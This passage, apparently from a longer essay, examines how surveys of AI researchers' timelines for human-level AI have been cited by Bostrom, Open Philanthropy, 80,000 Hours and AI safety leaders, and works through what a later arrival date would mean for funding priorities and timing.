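Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. Bostrom and Müller ran a survey for the book and told the researchers they invited that the results would go into it. They received 170 answers from four groups. The 72 people in the largest group had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, and their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, which was also the median for all respondents. The median was 2050 among the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire".

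Bostrom reports the combined figures in the first chapter of the book but warns readers not to make much of them. He concludes only that human-level AI has a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century and that the subject deserves a closer look. He also thinks the respondents gave too little probability to late dates, which suggests he was not trying to exaggerate the urgency. He uses the survey mainly to answer the charge that the question is science fiction.

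Müller and Bostrom's paper on their survey relies on it more heavily. They say they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to get well-founded predictions. But they then argue that experts' views are reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence, since experts expect it within a few decades and think it may well be bad for humanity. That argument works only if the experts' perceptions are evidence about the future.

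They then give a more modest argument that doesn't rely on experts. They know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will stop, or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity, so people should investigate the risks. This is enough to justify some research, but it doesn't help a funder decide how much research to fund or how soon.

### Open Philanthropy's decision

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority that year. The ESPAI can't have influenced the decision, because its first results came out a year later.

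In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained the thinking of the funder, which he led at the time. To discuss when transformative AI might arrive, he started with expert surveys and trends. He then took "another approach" and considered how many different advances AI still needed, how fast the field had been moving and which problems remained open. He concluded that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

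The ESPAI later provided a rough check on that figure. In the 2016 wave, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was also 10% for HLMI, but 0.01% for FAOL. Karnofsky could have cited the HLMI result in support of his estimate, and a critic could have cited the FAOL result against it.

Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. None of these ratings requires human-level AI to arrive in a particular year. Open Philanthropy's web page on this area of its work, which has the same title, calls confident forecasts "difficult or impossible". Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) says his view of AI risk changed over several years, which doesn't sound like a reaction to one survey.

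The funder also had to consider whether experts had raised false alarms before. Muehlhauser wrote a short study of AI timelines for it, and then a review of old predictions, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. After that period, few experts discussed the possibility that human-level AI might arrive in the medium term. His review weakens the common joke that AI has always been 20 years away, but it doesn't make any new predicted date more likely.

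### Models instead of opinions

By 2020, Open Philanthropy had its own forecast, which didn't depend on what AI researchers expected. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which Open Philanthropy lists among its staff's key writings, estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI system.

Cotra first estimates how much computation the training would take, using comparisons with biology. One is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another is all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. She then estimates how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how fast computing will get cheaper and how much companies or governments will spend. Training becomes affordable in the first year *t* for which

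spending(*t*) / price of computation(*t*) ≥ computation required(*t*)

Cotra's median was around 2050. Readers can dispute each of her inputs separately, which they can't do with a survey respondent's guess. But the largest biological comparison is more than a trillion times the smallest, so the date depends heavily on how she weights them, which is again a matter of opinion.

Karnofsky compared several such methods with the ESPAI in *AI Timelines: Where the Arguments, and the "Experts," Stand* (2021). He took the 2016 wave to imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. His own estimates for transformative AI by the same years were more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds. He noted that a slightly different wording had produced much later answers, a caveat that many writers leave out. He also wrote that his claims didn't contradict an expert consensus but weren't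 supported by one either. He therefore used the survey to show that he wasn't contradicting the experts, and based the forecast itself on other arguments.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, used the 2023 wave in a similar way. In *Shrinking AGI Timelines* (2025), Benjamin Todd reviews forecasts by company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus users and superforecasters, and finds reasons to distrust each group. He concludes that expert opinion cannot settle whether AGI will arrive soon, and prefers to reason from what drives AI progress. But he argues that AGI by 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, so nobody should dismiss it as science fiction.

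### Fifty-nine safety leaders

People who work on AI safety now expect human-level AI much sooner than the ESPAI's respondents do. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees by what year AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published, and the median was 2033.

| | Safety leaders, February 2026 | ESPAI, December 2024 |
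|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 59 summit attendees | 1,580 published AI researchers |
| What machines must be able to do | More than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | Every task, or every occupation |
| 50% date | 2033 | 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations |
| How the organisers combined answers | Median of the years given | Average of probability curves |

The summit's organisers took the wording of their question from FAOL. They asked about jobs and kept FAOL's test for when a job counts as automatable. Based on wording, the summit's date of 2033 is more comparable to FAOL's 2098 than to HLMI's 2042, which puts the groups 65 years apart instead of nine.

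Some of the gap must come from the definition, because automating 90% of roles is easier than automating all of them. If the last tenth included the hardest jobs and took decades, both groups could be right. But the definition still covers much physical work, and one attendee said a question about computer jobs alone would have moved their date only one to three years earlier. The safety leaders had also seen 14 more months of news than the ESPAI's respondents, and nobody asked them about surgeons and AI researchers before the main question.

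The rest of the gap probably comes from who was asked. All 59 dates from safety leaders fall between 2027 and 2045, and the latest is only three years after the ESPAI's HLMI date. Among the ESPAI respondents who gave years for HLMI in 2023, at least 15% thought it would take 50 years or more to reach a 50% chance. The median safety leader's answer of seven years would have been among roughly the earliest 15% of those answers.

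We should expect a group of safety leaders to give early dates because, as one commenter on the results pointed out, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make AI safety their career. Another commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them essays promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought many attendees had made up their minds before reading the essays. Even if the essays changed no one's mind, the selection of attendees makes the 2033 date only weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, though it does show what this community believes.

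The two groups are closer on risk. According to Portfolio, the median researcher in the December 2024 wave gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, up from 5% the year before. The median safety leader gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

Summit attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving more resources to the risk of AI systems with the wrong goals taking over, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards giving less. The survey can't show that expecting AGI sooner caused people to prioritise this risk, because people who worry about takeover for other reasons may also be more receptive to arguments for early dates.

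### Do safety advocates trust researchers only when it suits them?

Critics accuse the AI safety community of citing AI researchers when they sound worried and calling them bad forecasters when they expect human-level AI to take a long time. An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how this can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

80,000 Hours asked a software developer to comment on a draft about careers in software engineering, which included the claim that many experts now thought current machine-learning methods could plausibly lead to transformative AI. He objected to the word "now", which implied that their number was growing, and asked for evidence. By his account, a senior figure at Anthropic replied that the number was growing and that such an important point shouldn't be lost because it was hard to measure. The draft's author had no good data beyond the AI Impacts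 surveys and kept the sentence.

The author later defended it on the forum. He considered it a modest claim because it said "many experts" and not "most". He had also asked people in the field how their colleagues' views had changed, which he thought was a better guide for an outsider than looking for trends in technical papers. He admitted that his choice of contacts might have biased what he heard.

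The surveys didn't support this claim, although talking to researchers is a sensible way to learn about a field. Another participant noted that surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022 had all put a 50% chance of human-level AI at around 2060, while the effective altruism community seemed to have moved towards much earlier dates. The forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL did become much earlier in the 2023 survey. But the ESPAI has no question about whether current methods are enough to reach either one, and 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI.

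The developer also thought the community paid too little attention to the many capable engineers at companies like Google who weren't worried about AI. He argued that if these engineers understand the technology better than most safety researchers do, their lack of worry should count as evidence.

Safety advocates can reply that they use the surveys to show that a view isn't fringe, which is a much weaker claim than the one they reject. Researchers who hold the view are evidence of that even if they forecast poorly. Bostrom, Karnofsky and Todd all use the surveys roughly in this way and admit that researchers' forecasts are unreliable, so the charge doesn't fit them well.

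It does fit anyone who expects a sceptic to move towards the researchers but won't move themselves. Take a sceptic who thinks human-level AI is 100 years away and a safety leader who thinks it is seven. If each gives the ESPAI's 18 years for HLMI as much weight as their own estimate, averaging on a logarithmic scale as in the earlier worked example, the new estimates are

√(100 × 18) ≈ 42 years for the sceptic

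√(7 × 18) ≈ 11 years for the safety leader

Adding the 74 years for FAOL with the same weight gives about 51 and 21 years. A safety leader who has studied the question for years could fairly give the survey less weight than this, and so could a sceptic who has studied it as long.

### Who pays for the ESPAI?

The surveys' funding also raises suspicion, because Open Philanthropy has both used AI Impacts' work and given it grants. People supported by a funder that has already spent heavily on AI risk might feel some pressure to find that researchers are worried.

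Katja Grace thinks this is unlikely. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey also goes to the respondents, about 2,000 people at $50 each. She finds it hard to see why anyone would spend $100,000 to make the sample less biased and then bias the answers.

Her first point is less reassuring than she suggests. Money may be easy to find because funders already care about AI risk. If so, they influence which surveys get run, even if they never influence the answers. A funder worried about copyright or unemployment might have paid for a different questionnaire.

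The published results are better evidence against deliberate bias. In every wave, the organisers have reported a FAOL date at least half a century later than the HLMI date, although leaving out the FAOL date would have made AI look more urgent. AI Impacts has also released all the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey, so readers can recalculate the results.

Grace doesn't recommend spending money based on the exact numbers. She thinks a better response to such rough estimates is often urgent, more careful analysis of the problems they point to. AI Impacts does that kind of analysis, so it would benefit if funders took her advice, but the advice fits what the surveys can support.

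### Would 2098 change the case?

The usual reply to doubts about the date is that AI risk deserves money even if human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon. Karnofsky's 2016 argument needed only a 10% chance within 20 years. A funder could accept this reasoning but believe the FAOL answers instead of the HLMI ones.

In 2023, researchers who were asked for the chance within 20 years gave an average of 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. (The FAOL headline date was 2116 then, so the average for a forecast centred on 2098 would probably be higher.) If a grant does good only when human-level AI arrives in that period, its expected value is

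chance of arrival × reduction in risk × size of the loss

and moving from HLMI to FAOL divides the value by about three. A grant that was worth ten times its cost is now worth 3.4 times its cost. The funder should still make it if the only alternative is to do nothing.

But cause prioritization means choosing between problems. If the best malaria grant is worth five times its cost, AI ranks above malaria under the HLMI answers but below it under the FAOL answers. The reply about modest probabilities therefore shows that AI risk deserves some money, but not that it deserves more than other causes.

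The result also depends on using the average answers rather than the medians. The median answers were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, and with those the value of the same grant falls from ten times its cost to two-thirds of its cost. A funder who considers every respondent equally credible should use the average, because the minority who think FAOL could come soon may be right.

Some defenders answer that human extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, so the loss is large enough to outweigh any such reduction. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The expected value of this century and all later ones, given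 survival of this one, is *v* / *r*, so the benefit is

*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth one century of human life. The gain is no larger because later risks would probably end humanity before long anyway. That is still a huge benefit, but not the almost unlimited one that would make even a small probability decisive. To get a much larger value, a defender has to argue that the risk will fall sharply after this century. Some do, for instance because they expect a well-designed AI to protect humanity from later dangers.

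A later date would also affect when funders should spend. If a funder's investments grow by 4% a year after inflation, a dollar saved for 18 years becomes about two dollars, and a dollar saved for 74 years becomes about 18. To be worth spending early, money spent now on a danger expected in 2098 must therefore do about 18 times as much good per dollar as money spent shortly before it. Training the first researchers in a field might do that, because they go on to train others. Paying for safety tests of this year's models almost certainly wouldn't, unless those models are dangerous for other reasons.

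A funder planning around 2098 would therefore save more and put a larger share of its spending into training and basic research. It couldn't save everything, because even the FAOL answers give about a one-in-eight chance that the machines arrive within 20 years. If it planned around the safety leaders' 2033 instead, the same funder would spend quickly and might hesitate to fund a six-year doctorate.
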